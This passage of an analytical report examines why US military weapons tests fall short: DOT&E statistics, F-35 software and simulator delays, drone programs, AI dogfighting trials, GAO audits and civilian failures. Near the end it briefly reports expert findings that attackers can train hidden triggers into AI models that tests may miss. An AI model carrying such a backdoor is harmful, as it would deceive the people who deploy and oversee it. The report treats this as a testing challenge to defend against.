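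The year before, the office rejected one master plan, also because the program lacked the resources to carry it out. Rejections are rare and are sometimes reversed. In fiscal 2020, for instance, DOT&E rejected a live-fire plan for a new frigate, then approved it after changes.

The office often approves test plans with caveats, so an approved plan can have a known gap from the start. Common caveats in 2025 were that the program should test all of the system's intended capabilities, improve its plans for validating simulations, or cover more of the conditions in which the weapon might operate, including arctic and tropical ones. Another was that the plan had too few resources or test events.

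The office declines to certify a larger share of the test strategies for programs on the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast track for prototypes and rapid fielding. It certified 43 of the 55 strategies it reviewed in fiscal 2023, and 37 of 45 in 2024. In both years the main reason for withholding certification was inadequate resources for testing the system under realistic conditions, including cyberattack and electronic interference. In 2024 the office did not review strategies for another 52 programs, because the strategies were still in development or had not been made available.

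Funding for tests in an approved plan is a smaller problem. In fiscal 2024 the office checked whether programs with approved plans could pay for the rest of their testing. Of 134 programs, 71 had adequate funding and 15 had finished testing. Only 21 had an identified shortfall, up from 7 of 131 the year before. The future testing costs of 26 others were uncertain because the programs had changed and needed new plans. If a third of tests are inadequate and a sixth of programs lack money, funding shortfalls are unlikely to explain all the inadequate tests. Some programs have the funds but lack the time, the equipment or a realistic target, and others field the weapon before testing is done.

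### What the tests found

The office also counts its verdicts on the weapons themselves. It published 28 system evaluations in fiscal 2025. In 10 of them, which covered early tests or early fielding, it lacked the data to fully assess effectiveness, suitability or survivability, so it described the system's progress instead. In 8 of the 28, it had planned to leave out at least one of the three qualities because an earlier report had covered it or it was out of scope. Each quality received a verdict in fewer than half of the evaluations.

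| Verdict | Fiscal 2025: yes / partly / no | Fiscal 2016–2024: yes / partly / no |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 / 4 / 3 (36% yes) | 89 / 51 / 27 (53% yes) |
| Suitable | 3 / 2 / 8 (23% yes) | 77 / 24 / 58 (48% yes) |
| Survivable | 6 / 2 / 4 (50% yes) | 40 / 35 / 57 (30% yes) |

The 2025 figures look worse than the earlier ones for effectiveness and suitability and better for survivability, but they cover very few systems. If the nine-year rates still held, 4 or fewer of 11 systems would be effective about one time in five, 3 or fewer of 13 would be suitable about one time in 17, and 6 or more of 12 would be survivable about one time in eight. Only the suitability figure gives much reason to suspect a change, and a single year can't confirm it.

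The nine-year figures are more informative. Over that period, the office found about half of the systems fully effective, about half fully suitable and under a third fully survivable. Common problems in 2025 included immature software, poor reliability, unreliable network connections, weak cyber defenses and inadequate training. All ten systems that fell short on suitability had problems with reliability and availability, safety or training. Testers can usually find faults like these with few trials.

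Some of the faults in the fiscal 2022 evaluations could be found without any new technique, through operational tests under the conditions in which soldiers would use the systems. One system performed badly at night. Another, a command post, did not have enough secure long-range communications when soldiers used it on the move, which developmental testing had not anticipated.

### Why the counts favor the capacity claim

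The counts are weak evidence for the capacity claim. No cause on the 2025 list is purely a matter of technique, which fits the claim, but the office's way of grading would produce a similar list even if technique were a serious problem.

The office grades tests whose plans it approved. If a plan left out some danger, the office probably missed it too, and it may be slow to mark the test down for its own mistake. It also has little reason to approve a plan that nobody could carry out, so plans are unlikely to require evidence that no known method can supply, such as proof that a network fails less than once in a billion hours. A test can't be marked down for lacking evidence its plan didn't require. The grade therefore mostly reflects whether testers did the feasible things they had agreed to do, which is close to whether they had the capacity to do them.

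The limits of technique are more likely to appear among the "limitations" that DOT&E records even for tests it considers adequate. In fiscal 2022 it noted at least one limitation in 27 of 28 evaluations, so at least 20 of that year's 21 adequate tests had one. In 2023 it noted limitations in 26 of 34 evaluations, including at least 16 of the 24 adequate tests. The limitations recorded in 2025 include safety restrictions, networks closed to cyber testers, and computer models that omit some of the ways a weapon can damage a system. Many limitations come from missing equipment or data, so counting them doesn't measure shortfalls in technique either. But they show that an "adequate" test is one that is good enough for an evaluation, even if it leaves some questions open.

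The counts could be biased in the other direction. An office whose job is to demand testing may set a high standard, as service officials complained to GAO in 1997, and some of the tests it rates less than adequate may have given commanders all the information they needed.

The evaluations are also not a random sample of Pentagon programs, because the office mainly chooses to oversee programs that are expensive, militarily important or of interest to Congress. Cheaper programs might have less money for testing, or they might be simpler to test. The oversight list also changes, and it shrank by about a third in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Each year's count includes only the listed programs that reached a reportable test or decision that year.

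The grades have become harder for outsiders to check. POGO found that on July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, which the Pentagon described as a security measure. The reports were still online in mid-August for anyone who knew their addresses, and POGO has published its own links to them. Readers can use the reports to check the totals but not to regrade the tests, because some of the underlying evaluations are classified.

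The most serious weakness of these totals for studying software is that DOT&E pools all kinds of systems, combining command networks and payroll systems with trucks, body armor and torpedoes. A failing grade might mean that a program skipped the cyberattack test of its software or that it never drove its vehicle in the arctic. The office wrote in 2020 that software now defines nearly every military system, so few of the grades are wholly irrelevant. But the totals can't show whether software gets worse testing than hardware, or whether technique limits software testing more often. Answering those questions requires the records of individual programs.

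## Test records of individual programs

The yearly totals show how many tests fall short, but explaining why requires the history of individual programs. The F-35 fighter has an unusually full public history because GAO has reviewed it every year since 2001. Most of the other cases come from DOT&E's report for fiscal 2025. These programs depend on complex software or fly without a crew, and their entries explain why the testing went as it did. Three had adequate tests. The cases can show how testing fails but not how often, because troubled programs tend to get longer explanations and some results are classified.

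### The simulator that held up the F-35

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the US services and their allies. Its missions include attacks on heavily defended areas. Testers cannot reproduce its most complex missions with real aircraft, so the program needed a simulator that runs the fighter's own mission software alongside models of other weapons and modern threats. Initial operational testing could not end until testers had completed 64 trials in the simulator. According to Navy Times, these covered defense against aircraft and cruise missiles, as well as attacks on enemy aircraft, ground targets and air defenses.

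The Pentagon had hoped to decide on full-rate production of the F-35 in December 2019. In August 2020 the program office determined that the simulator did not fully represent the aircraft, so testers could not use it until engineers fixed it, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2021). By October 2022 nearly three-quarters of the simulator's components looked likely to pass accreditation. The program completed accreditation in September 2023 and ran the 64 trials the same month, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024). DOT&E issued a classified evaluation in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March, more than four years late.

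GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022) warned that the Pentagon was planning to buy up to 152 aircraft a year before reaching the full-rate production milestone. The program had delivered over 900 aircraft, more than a third of the planned total, by the time it got approval. Dan Grazier, an analyst at POGO, complained to Navy Times that operational units were getting underdeveloped fighters. Lockheed Martin pointed out that F-35As on combat deployments and exercises had been fit to fly missions more than 80 percent of the time. That figure measures availability and is little evidence of how the fighter would perform against modern air defenses.

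The delay is hard to classify as a limit of capacity or of technique. More flying would not have produced the missing evidence, and in August 2020 nobody had a simulator that could. GAO attributes the wait to trouble in developing the simulator, and the trials took less than a month once it worked. During those years the shortfall was mainly one of technique, but it was temporary, because the Pentagon eventually got the evidence at a price it was willing to pay. If an earlier start would have avoided the wait, part of the shortfall was in capacity. Buying hundreds of aircraft in the meantime was a separate decision, which a lack of methods or testers did not force.

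Since 2023 the obstacle has been money. The simulator needs a new model of the aircraft for each software release that testers want to try. In August 2024 engineers began installing the model for a release called 30R08, and DOT&E expected formal accreditation in fiscal 2027, some five years after that release first flew. The program planned to fund only two models after that one, which DOT&E considers unacceptable. The program office says it will order more as its modernization plan matures. Until it does, the shortfall is in capacity, because the method now exists and has worked.

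Two Army air defense programs had more ordinary problems with their simulators. One is a new missile launcher for protecting fixed sites. The Army planned a large set of simulated engagements for a demonstration between July and November 2024, but it had not accredited the model of the missile's flight. The model failed to simulate a flight for most of the launches that soldiers ordered. DOT&E set aside the performance results from that phase, which left two live missile flights as its only basis for judging effectiveness. This was probably a capacity shortfall, because the Navy and Air Force already use the missile and someone could have checked the model before the demonstration.

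The other program is IBCS, the command network whose software kept aborting in 2016. Its latest operational test began late, in June 2025, because of problems with the tools that simulate enemy threats. The Army's testers accredited the tools, but the program could not resolve every problem, and DOT&E postponed judging the system's effectiveness until a retest. DOT&E had recommended a better set of simulation tools in each of its three previous annual reports.

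### Thirteen iterations of one release

F-35 software releases numbered in the 30s run on the fighter's older computers, and those numbered in the 40s run on new ones, known as Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3). The program planned to deliver a small batch of improvements every six months. GAO found in 2021 that the program routinely underestimated the work, and that October it moved to yearly releases. DOT&E compares the last three releases for the older computers.

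| | 30R06 | 30R07 | 30R08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations planned | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Iterations needed | 7 | 8 | At least 13 |
| First developmental flight | August 2020 | April 2021 | December 2021 |
| Due to reach units | April 2021 | May 2022 | March 2023 |
| Reached units | September 2021 | May 2022 | Not by September 2025 |
| All planned capabilities | Yes | No | No |

A joint team from the United States, Britain and Australia runs the operational tests. In February 2024 it ordered testing of the 30R08 software release stopped, citing critical deficiencies and general instability. It allowed limited testing again in October and completed one trial with a guided bomb. Full operational missions with the release did not begin until September 2025, during a large exercise called Gray Flag.

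The team wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08 in fiscal 2025, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the reports were about functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E takes this as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing. Regression testing means rerunning old tests after each change to check that the change has not broken anything.

The stop order falls under "not ready to test", because extra money for the operational testers would not have stabilized the software. But the software was unready partly because the developers had lacked testing capacity earlier. They did too little regression testing, which is a standard method, and they had too few aircraft. Most of their test fleet had already moved to the new computers, so the operational team spent most of the year flying interim versions to help the developers find faults. GAO reported in 2024 that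 TR-3 was taking up most of the capacity in the software laboratories and in flight testing, and that the program did not expect new test aircraft until 2029.

Poor management also contributed. In 2021 GAO found that the program office relied mainly on the contractor's monthly reports, which often contained old data, and had set no targets for software quality. Correcting these problems did not require a new way of testing. The office began using an automated dashboard in December 2021, but it took until September 2025 to show that it had set the targets and written them into its contracts.

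These faults turned up during a year of limited flying, and many were in functions that had already worked. Limits in technique therefore explain them less well than they explain rare faults, which tests could miss because software this large may have too many interactions for any set of tests to cover.

The program also lacks a dependable count of how often the F-35's mission systems become unstable, a common fault. The pilot may have to reset the systems in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. The fighter's maintenance database cannot log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended to underreport them after landing, so the official reliability figures miss some of the instability. DOT&E has recommended automatic recording in every annual report since fiscal 2022. The lack of automatic recording is a capacity shortfall that would probably be cheap to fix.

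### Cyber tests without testers

The F-35 program scheduled nine cyber tests for fiscal 2025 and carried out three. DOT&E attributes most of the delays to staff losses on the test team, and says the program office's funding priorities limited the opportunities to test. This closely fits the definition of a capacity shortfall, because the testers had plans and methods, and the three tests they completed found new deficiencies.

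The available aircraft also limited cyber testing. A realistic attack can damage the system under test, and the program would offer the testers only permanently grounded aircraft that its software developers were also using, so the testers had to avoid disruptive attacks. To fix this, the program office set aside a retired test aircraft for cyber work, but handed it over late.

DOT&E forecasts that the operational team will also have too few aircraft. The team needs eight fully equipped F-35s to fly in realistic formations, and because some are always under repair, the program must plan and pay for about 12. No service has measured the radar signature of an F-35 in flight since initial operational testing ended in 2023, although DOT&E says these measurements are necessary to judge whether the fighter remains stealthy. Only a few aircraft carry the necessary instruments, but the program plans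 to field ground equipment in 2026 that would let testers measure others.

### New computers without operational tests

Lockheed Martin was due to deliver the first F-35s with TR-3 computers in July 2023, but the software was unstable. Some test pilots had to restart their radar and electronic warfare systems in the air, according to GAO, and faulty data recording made it harder for engineers to find the causes. The services refused to accept the aircraft, so Lockheed Martin parked them and kept building more. GAO warned in May 2024 that the company was close to running out of space and that the government would bear much of the cost if something damaged the parked aircraft.

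The solution was for the services to accept aircraft with a cut-down version of the software, in which some of the older aircraft's combat functions were switched off. The Pentagon held back $5 million per aircraft until the new F-35s could fly in combat, and it had accepted 36 by mid-September 2024 (Losey, 2024, *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause*). A year later, 158 had been delivered. None of those that went to the US services was ready for combat, and testers had not completed a dedicated operational test of the new configuration. Meanwhile, a Navy depot began converting older aircraft and had finished its first F-35Bs by June 2026 (Satam, 2026, *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades*).

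The missing test falls under "not ready to test". The program office considered the first two TR-3 releases unsuitable for operational testing, and testing a fighter with combat functions disabled would have revealed little about how it fights. Accepting the aircraft is closer to "known and ignored", but that label is unfair to the officials, who knew what was missing and withheld money because of it. They also took on the risk that later tests would find faults in aircraft they already owned.

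Apart from those in the simulator's early years, none of these F-35 problems needed a new testing method. This supports the capacity claim, but a bigger test budget would have fixed only some of them. More money could have kept the cyber team together and bought more models for the simulator, but it could not have made 30R08 ready in 2023 unless the developers had also spent it on checking their own work.

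### Testers who cannot keep pace

U.S. Cyber Command is combining the software its forces use to attack and defend networks into a single system, the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture. It has six main components, including a data platform, a command and control system and a training range, and each gets updates on its own schedule. No one ran an operational test of the whole architecture in fiscal 2024 or 2025. Some components had limited tests, mostly of their resistance to cyberattack. According to DOT&E, the services' test agencies cannot respond to these programs' constantly changing demands, and the services continue to field capabilities without enough testing.

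In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's AI center, recalls that the Air Force used to upgrade its software in blocks every couple of years, which left time for several stages of testing. But AI updates may have to come within hours or days, especially in wartime. Shanahan suggests that combat units might need their own qualified testers, since there would be no time to send every update to a central facility.

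Another command system shows that testers can keep up with frequent releases, within limits. The Global Command and Control System – Joint gives commanders a shared picture of where forces are. In fiscal 2025 the program fielded two versions, and the Joint Interoperability Test Command, a Pentagon test organization, evaluated both at sites chosen in advance. The evaluations used real data and the system's regular operators, who helped write the test cases. But they took place after fielding, so the first users had the software before anyone had tested it with them. The system's cyber test was delayed until the next year because its planned host command was unavailable.

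Cyber Command has now made the same test organization the lead tester for its architecture. DOT&E says that adequate testing will also require a regular schedule and investment in test infrastructure, both matters of capacity. Cyber Command has not finished writing requirements for the architecture as a whole, so testers lack a complete standard to judge it against. Technique may also be a limit, because the testing will have to change along with the components and their surroundings, and nobody has yet shown how to do that for six components at once.

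### Three adequate tests

The Pentagon's system for issuing digital credentials, which controls who can log in to its networks, had a long and mostly successful series of tests. In 2021, DOT&E judged two of its three main parts effective and suitable, but found one part not survivable against moderately capable cyberattackers. The program then improved its tracking of the tokens that hold the credentials and repaired security problems, and testers ran another round in fiscal 2024. DOT&E called that round adequate and the token system suitable with limitations. The National Security Agency, which runs the program, declared full deployment in April 2025. The program fixed all but one of the problems in the part that had failed against cyberattack, but it did not repeat the operational cyber test before the deployment decision.

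The second case is MedCOP, a web application meant to give commanders an accurate picture of medical units, supplies and treatment facilities. In the test, it did not display data from outside sources accurately, so users had to open other systems to do their jobs. DOT&E found the testing adequate but MedCOP not effective. The program has since added more automatic data feeds and planned further tests for fiscal 2026.

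The third case is the Next Generation Jammer, a pair of pods that Navy aircraft carry to disrupt enemy radar and communications. It completed initial operational testing in December 2024. DOT&E found it at least as effective as the jammer it will replace, but not yet reliable enough to support operational missions. The testing was adequate, but only for the threats that the ranges could provide, which did not include a dense electronic battlefield or the newest enemy systems. DOT&E supplemented the flights with simulation data, but an adversary's best radar might still defeat the jammer.

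These tests needed no unusual methods. Testers of the credential system and MedCOP mainly needed representative users and a way to check the results. Capacity does not explain all of the success, though, because the results were also easy to check. A tester can compare a count of hospital beds on a screen with the true number, but has no such simple check for a fighter's performance in a war that has not happened.

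### Unmanned aircraft that were not ready

The MQ-25 Stingray is a carrier-based Boeing drone that will refuel other aircraft while a human operator controls it from a console. The Navy planned to decide on production in fiscal 2023, after an operational assessment that included the first trials at sea. Production delays and quality problems at suppliers left the Navy without an aircraft of the right design. In December 2022 it changed the criteria so that it could rely on flights Boeing had made with a prototype between 2019 and 2021.

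DOT&E rejected that evidence as inadequate. The prototype differed from the intended design in its internal structure, fuel system and communications. Boeing had also flown it from a Boeing ground station, while the fleet will use one from Lockheed Martin. The production decision slipped, and the first aircraft of the intended design arrived in May 2025. By the sorting rule, the MQ-25 was not ready to test, and the argument over the prototype was about whether to go ahead without a test.

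The Navy planned to start initial operational testing of the MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone, in January 2023, but DOT&E did not approve the plan because faults in the equipment for intercepting signals made realistic testing impossible. The Navy declared the Triton operational that July and has since fielded five more configurations without any operational test of their effectiveness or suitability. It may have felt pressure to hurry because Congress has barred it from retiring an older surveillance aircraft until it fields something at least as good.

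The Navy has also not demonstrated a reliable way to collect the Triton's signals data for analysis. The problem probably lies in the engineering of this particular drone, whose purpose is to gather such data, rather than in a shortfall of technique. The initial delay occurred because software and equipment were not ready. The later fieldings are capacity shortfalls under the rule, although the decision to field looks more like a choice than a lack of means.

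The Army's air-launched effects are more autonomous than either drone. Helicopters and other aircraft would release these small drones to find, deceive or attack enemy air defenses. The drones would work in swarms and redistribute tasks among themselves when one joined or dropped out, without direct orders from a human. The Army scheduled an operational demonstration for the summer of 2024 but canceled it because the technology was immature. In July 2025 the Army moved the program to an urgent purchasing track, and DOT&E removed the program from its oversight list.

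Testers might lack good methods for a swarm that reassigns its own tasks, but the program never got far enough to show whether they do. In all three unmanned programs, testing stopped because the product was unfinished, which is only weak evidence for or against the adequacy of testers' methods.

### AI pilots in simulated and real dogfights

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, got an autonomous system into realistic trials. In its Air Combat Evolution program, AI agents learned to dogfight in simulation, where one beat a human pilot. In December 2022, the developers loaded their software into the X-62A, a modified F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Safety pilots were on board and could take over.

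Success in the simulator did not carry over at first. Josh Wallin, who wrote a 2025 report on testing military AI for the think tank CNAS, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the novel behaviors that had excited developers in simulation gave test pilots reason to switch off the software and end the test.

This account doesn't show that the agents would have lost their fights, since a maneuver can be sound and still alarm the pilot. The simulated contests had not tested whether a pilot would tolerate such maneuvers. Wallin recommends involving operators from the start of development, which requires planning rather than a new technique. The live flights worked as tests because they exposed the problem quickly, while a human could still intervene.

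The later flights went better. Over 21 test flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software, often reprogramming the aircraft overnight, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. In September 2023 the X-62A fought a piloted F-16 for the first time, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced these as the first such tests in the air. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the school is located. This is compatible with Wallin's account if that account describes the earlier flights, before the engineers had retrained the agents.

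A safety system from the late 1990s, of a type called runtime assurance, made these trials possible by letting the school fly software whose behavior no one could fully predict. According to The Air Current, the system monitors more than 200 limits, and when the aircraft approaches one, it disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a pilot.

The flights are good evidence that a learned agent can fly a real fighter in close combat, but they provide little evidence of how reliable any version of the agent is. Engineers were changing the software overnight, and even if it had never changed, 21 flights without a failure would only have ruled out failure rates above about 13 percent. Officials told reporters that the agents "performed well in general" but would not give their record of wins and losses, according to Breaking Defense, so outsiders know even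 less about how well the agents fought.

Other Air Force tests suggest that testers can prepare for the move out of simulation. In July 2023 the 40th Flight Test Squadron let agents trained by trial and error in simulation control an XQ-58A, a large drone with nobody on board to take over. Bowers and Thomas (2024) describe the formal hazard analysis that the team carried out before the flight. Aerospace America reports that in a later series of about six flights, AI agents in the X-62A tried to dodge simulated missiles and mostly behaved as the crews expected. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook (2025) recommends combining a real aircraft with simulated threats in this way.

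Testing on the X-62A still leaves out much of what an AI pilot would face in war. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the aircraft lacks real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries, and that its missions are limited to air combat. The Air Force can buy some of what is missing, and it plans to turn F-16s in normal combat configuration into test aircraft for autonomy. A realistic enemy is harder to provide, because friendly pilots can imitate only the tactics they know.

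## Audits and expert reviews

Auditors compare an organization's conduct with a standard, such as a law, a policy or the practice of successful companies. They can usually demand budgets, contracts and internal emails, so they are better placed than testers to learn who cut a test and why. Test reports cover the weapon's performance and seldom explain why a program had too few aircraft or skipped a trial.

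Auditors are biased toward organizational causes because they address their recommendations to officials, who can change a policy or a budget but cannot produce a new statistical method on demand. If a test failed mainly because no adequate method existed, but the plan was also late and underfunded, an audit would probably report the lateness and the missing funds. A long list of organizational failings in audits is therefore weaker evidence for the claim about institutional capacity than it seems. An audit is stronger evidence if it shows that a known test would have caught a fault that users later encountered.

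### Pentagon policy and company practice

In December 2025 GAO published a review of the Pentagon's testing policies that had taken 28 months. Its standard came from its own 2023 study of companies that develop complex products quickly, from which it drew four practices:

- Testers take part early, when the program decides what to buy and how.
- Testing goes in repeated cycles alongside the design.
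- Testers can use the developer's *digital twin*, a virtual copy of the product that updates as data come in, and its *digital thread*, a shared record of data from the product's whole life.
- Users give feedback throughout.

GAO checked whether the policies required these practices on four routes for buying weapons: major programs, the middle tier, urgent purchases and software. It gave partial marks to a policy that included only some of a practice or applied it to only some of the routes. The services must follow department-wide policy, so GAO gave them credit only for requirements that went beyond it.

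The practices appeared mostly in the rules for software and urgent purchases. They were largely missing from the rules for major and middle-tier programs, which account for most of the spending. The Pentagon planned to invest about $2.3 trillion in 79 major programs and $44.5 billion in 20 middle-tier ones. Pentagon officials told GAO that two other policies, on systems engineering and digital engineering, contained many of the missing practices, but GAO reviewed those policies and found the same gaps.

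GAO did not score guidance, such as the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), because programs may ignore it. The guidebook recommends iterative testing and extensive simulation. This shows that the Pentagon knows the methods, which fits the claim that institutional capacity limits testing.

GAO read the plans of eight programs to see what they did in practice. It left out classified programs and favored those that seemed likely to use modern tools, which should have made the results look better. Even so, none of the eight had considered using digital twins to support repeated testing. Officials from nearly half said they had not asked testers for advice when writing the acquisition strategy. All eight were major or middle-tier programs, so GAO could not compare them with programs under the better-scoring software rules. The review shows that the practices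 are rare, but it does not establish that adopting them improves testing.

The T-7A, a Boeing training jet for the Air Force, illustrates the problems caused by involving testers late. Its acquisition strategy does not describe timely access to Boeing's test data and digital model. Air Force testers depend on acquisition officials to negotiate such access through the contract, and they told GAO that these negotiations have sometimes taken an extra year. According to Aviation Week's *T-7A Test Delays Continue, Production Decision Imminent*, the Air Force expected to decide on production before initial operational testing began in 2027.

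GAO criticizes the test plans for new sensors on the F-22 fighter because they do not consider how to use continuing feedback from users. DOT&E's *F-22A* reports a more basic problem. The F-22s used for operational testing lack the instruments to record accurate results for whole missions, so the Air Force cannot adequately evaluate those missions. Both are capacity shortfalls, but better feedback would not replace the missing instruments. GAO probably missed the second problem because it was comparing documents with a list of practices that did not include instruments.

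The third example is the Army's future assault aircraft, the MV-75. Breaking Defense's *To field weapons quicker, Pentagon should improve testing and evaluation process* (2025) reports GAO's view that repeated testing could get soldiers into the cockpit sooner. GAO's main concern in the review is speed. The average time major programs expect to take to deliver a first capability has risen from 10 years in 2019 to about 12. Repeated testing might also find more faults, since testers would see the design earlier, but GAO did not measure that.

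Some of the evidence in the audit suggests that incentives also limit testing. Navy testers told GAO that the acquisition system gives program managers little reason to contact them early, and that many programs delay testing while they deal with other problems. GAO regards test failures as a symptom of the unrealistic business cases that programs start with, which include optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will perform in tests. More testers would expose these flaws sooner, but they would not make the business cases more realistic.

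### Thirteen recommendations, all open

GAO made the same three recommendations to the Pentagon's own test officials and to each of the three military departments. It said their policies should require testers' advice on acquisition strategies, repeated testing with digital twins, and agreements on how users will give feedback. In a thirteenth recommendation, GAO said acquisition officials should require programs to obtain and use the testers' advice.

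| Addressed to | Response in the audit | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon test officials (3) | Partly agreed | End of 2026 |
| Air Force (3) | Agreed | End of 2026 |
| Army (3) | Agreed | End of 2027 |
| Navy (3) | Partly agreed with two, rejected one | End of 2027 for two, no date for the third |
| Pentagon acquisition officials (1) | Agreed | January 2028 |

GAO lists all 13 recommendations as open, and its latest notes date from March 2026. Its tracking page reverses two of the responses, listing the Pentagon's test officials as agreeing fully and the Air Force as agreeing partially.

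The dates also conflict with the Pentagon's statement to GAO that its test officials lacked the authority to require testers' involvement in acquisition strategies until acquisition officials changed their own policy. The test officials plan to finish their revisions about a year before the acquisition officials do, so they might have to leave out the requirement or delay their revisions.

The Navy rejected the recommendation on user agreements because its policy already directs programs to work with fleet operators when planning tests. GAO considers this weaker than an agreement that sets out how users will contribute throughout testing. The Pentagon also asked GAO to estimate the costs and savings of its advice. GAO replied that the Pentagon needs to weigh costs, but gave no estimate. This is a serious omission, because the capacity claim is useful to a budget official only with an estimate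 of what the extra capacity would cost and what it would prevent.

### The Navy's aging test ship

GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) covers the operational testing of ships, drawing on the test plans of nine programs and on visits to test sites. It gives better evidence than the policy review because its examples include equipment that auditors could see.

The Navy operates the *Paul F. Foster*, a retired destroyer, by remote control. It uses the ship for live tests of the systems that protect ships from missiles at close range, because these tests would be too dangerous with a crew on board. The Navy also uses data from the tests to validate its simulations.

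The ship has served for nearly 50 years, and its steel and aluminum hull is deteriorating. Welding could damage the hull further, so workers have covered many weak spots with composite patches. Low-pressure water blew a hole in one tank during cleaning. Persistent communication errors in the remote-control system leave operators without part of the steering, although the Navy plans an upgrade.

The ship last entered a dry dock in 2012. The Navy put off maintenance between 2018 and 2022 because several programs were behind schedule and needed the ship for tests. It sought a dry-dock period for fiscal 2022 but did not receive the funding. It studied possible replacements between 2013 and 2023, but in October 2024 the Secretary of the Navy extended the service of the five candidate destroyers.

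Acquisition officials told GAO that they have no requirement for a test ship after fiscal 2029. Testers expect to need one well into the 2030s, partly because missiles are improving and ship programs usually run late. GAO agrees with the testers, noting that future programs have not yet reached the stage at which they would state a requirement. If the ship fails before the Navy replaces it, the shortfall will be in capacity rather than technique, because the Navy has used the method since 2006.

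One Navy simulation, which took decades of steady funding and extensive data collection, has cut the number of live tests it supports by at least half and saved millions of dollars. Such tools are scarce because individual programs pay for testing, and none wants to maintain a simulation for others or depend on another program's funding. Seven ship programs told GAO that they have no digital thread. Testers send data on hard drives, which one center stores in warehouses. Some testers have crossed the country for a test only to find that nobody had prepared the equipment.

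Better coordination could fix much of this without new techniques. It could also do much to fix GAO's third finding, that the sailors who will use the ships often have little part in planning the tests. Navy testers said the older approach checked ships against specifications written years earlier, so a ship could pass without meeting the fleet's needs.

GAO also lists limits that are harder to blame on organization. Bad weather can cancel a test, rules protecting marine mammals restrict where and how the Navy tests, and some trials are too dangerous to run with a crew. A new ship may also be away on operations, which may be the right choice even when it delays testing. Operations explain part of the delay in testing the carrier *Gerald R. Ford*, whose initial operational testing began in August 2022 and may not finish until fiscal 2027.

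GAO's three recommendations all deal with organization and equipment: bringing fleet users into planning, deciding how to keep the test ship's capability, and planning for shared digital tools. GAO lists all three as open. The Navy rejected the first, though it plans to advise programs to invite fleet representatives.

### Three civilian projects

Weapons programs have unusual problems, such as secret threats and dangerous trials. Civilian projects without those problems have also cut tests.

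Canada's government bought the Phoenix system to pay about 290,000 federal employees. The auditor general's 2018 audit, *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System*, found that the contractor, IBM, had estimated the cost at C$274 million in 2012, when the approved budget was C$155 million. Executives at the procurement department removed functions and compressed the schedule rather than ask for more money. In 2015 they canceled a pilot with one department that would have shown whether the system was ready. They did so because the software still had serious defects and they could not reschedule the pilot without delaying the launch. Phoenix went live in early 2016. By mid-2017, about 150,000 employees were waiting for pay problems to be corrected.

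A pilot is a standard method, so canceling it was a capacity shortfall, caused partly by the small budget. But the executives also knew about serious defects and launched anyway, so Phoenix also fits "known and ignored". A larger testing budget would have helped only if they had been willing to act on the results.

The US Census Bureau planned to rehearse the 2020 count at three sites in 2018 but held the full rehearsal at only one, Providence County in Rhode Island, citing uncertain funding. It had already canceled field tests in Puerto Rico and on two Native American reservations for the same reason. GAO warned that problems could go undiscovered. During the census, the online questionnaire ran without a major outage. The effect of the missing rehearsals is hard to isolate because the pandemic disrupted the fieldwork so much. The census is a clear example of too little money for planned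 tests, but not of software failing as a result.

Boeing's Starliner capsule shows that a well-funded team can also leave out a known test. On its first orbital flight, an uncrewed mission in December 2019, Starliner set its clock about 11 hours wrong, used too much fuel and could not reach the International Space Station. During the flight, engineers found another software error that could have made two parts of the spacecraft collide after separating. Boeing had tested the software in segments. A company manager told reporters that this had seemed more logical than a single run from launch to docking, which would have taken more than 25 hours. A joint review by NASA and Boeing made 80 recommendations, including a full end-to-end test before each flight. Boeing set aside $410 million to repeat the flight, which it did in 2022.

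This counts as a shortfall of capacity rather than technique, because twenty-five hours of testing is very little for a spacecraft. Boeing seems to have had enough money and staff, but its engineers misjudged which test mattered. A rule requiring the full run would have helped more than a larger budget.

These cases are all famous failures except the census, which GAO watched closely, so they cannot show how common such cuts are. They show that organizations skip ordinary tests even when neither an enemy nor secrecy complicates the work. They are weak evidence about the limits of technique, because auditors and journalists tend to remember projects in which an obvious test would have helped.

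### What the expert panels found about AI

Expert panels have more freedom than auditors to report that nobody knows how to test something. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), which the Air Force requested, also makes many organizational criticisms. The committee found that the Air Force had no standard process for testing AI and had not budgeted for the digital infrastructure it needed. Nobody below the service's top leaders had the authority to fix these problems across the whole department. The committee's main remedy was to appoint a senior official with that authority.

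It also cited Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to analyze drone video, where a contractor's evaluation system cut the time needed to assess a model from months to hours. The National Academies committee expected the Air Force to catch up fairly quickly if its leaders supplied the money, staff and policies.

The committee's findings on method are less encouraging:

- An attacker can train a hidden trigger into a model, and the best available tests may not detect it until someone activates it.
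- Defenses against manipulated inputs work against known attacks but not new ones.
- No metrics exist for how the errors of large language models affect the tasks that people use them for.
- The available test tools mostly measure a model's accuracy in isolation and say little about the whole weapon.

More money for testing could fund research into these problems, but it could not produce an answer in time for a program manager who needs one next year.

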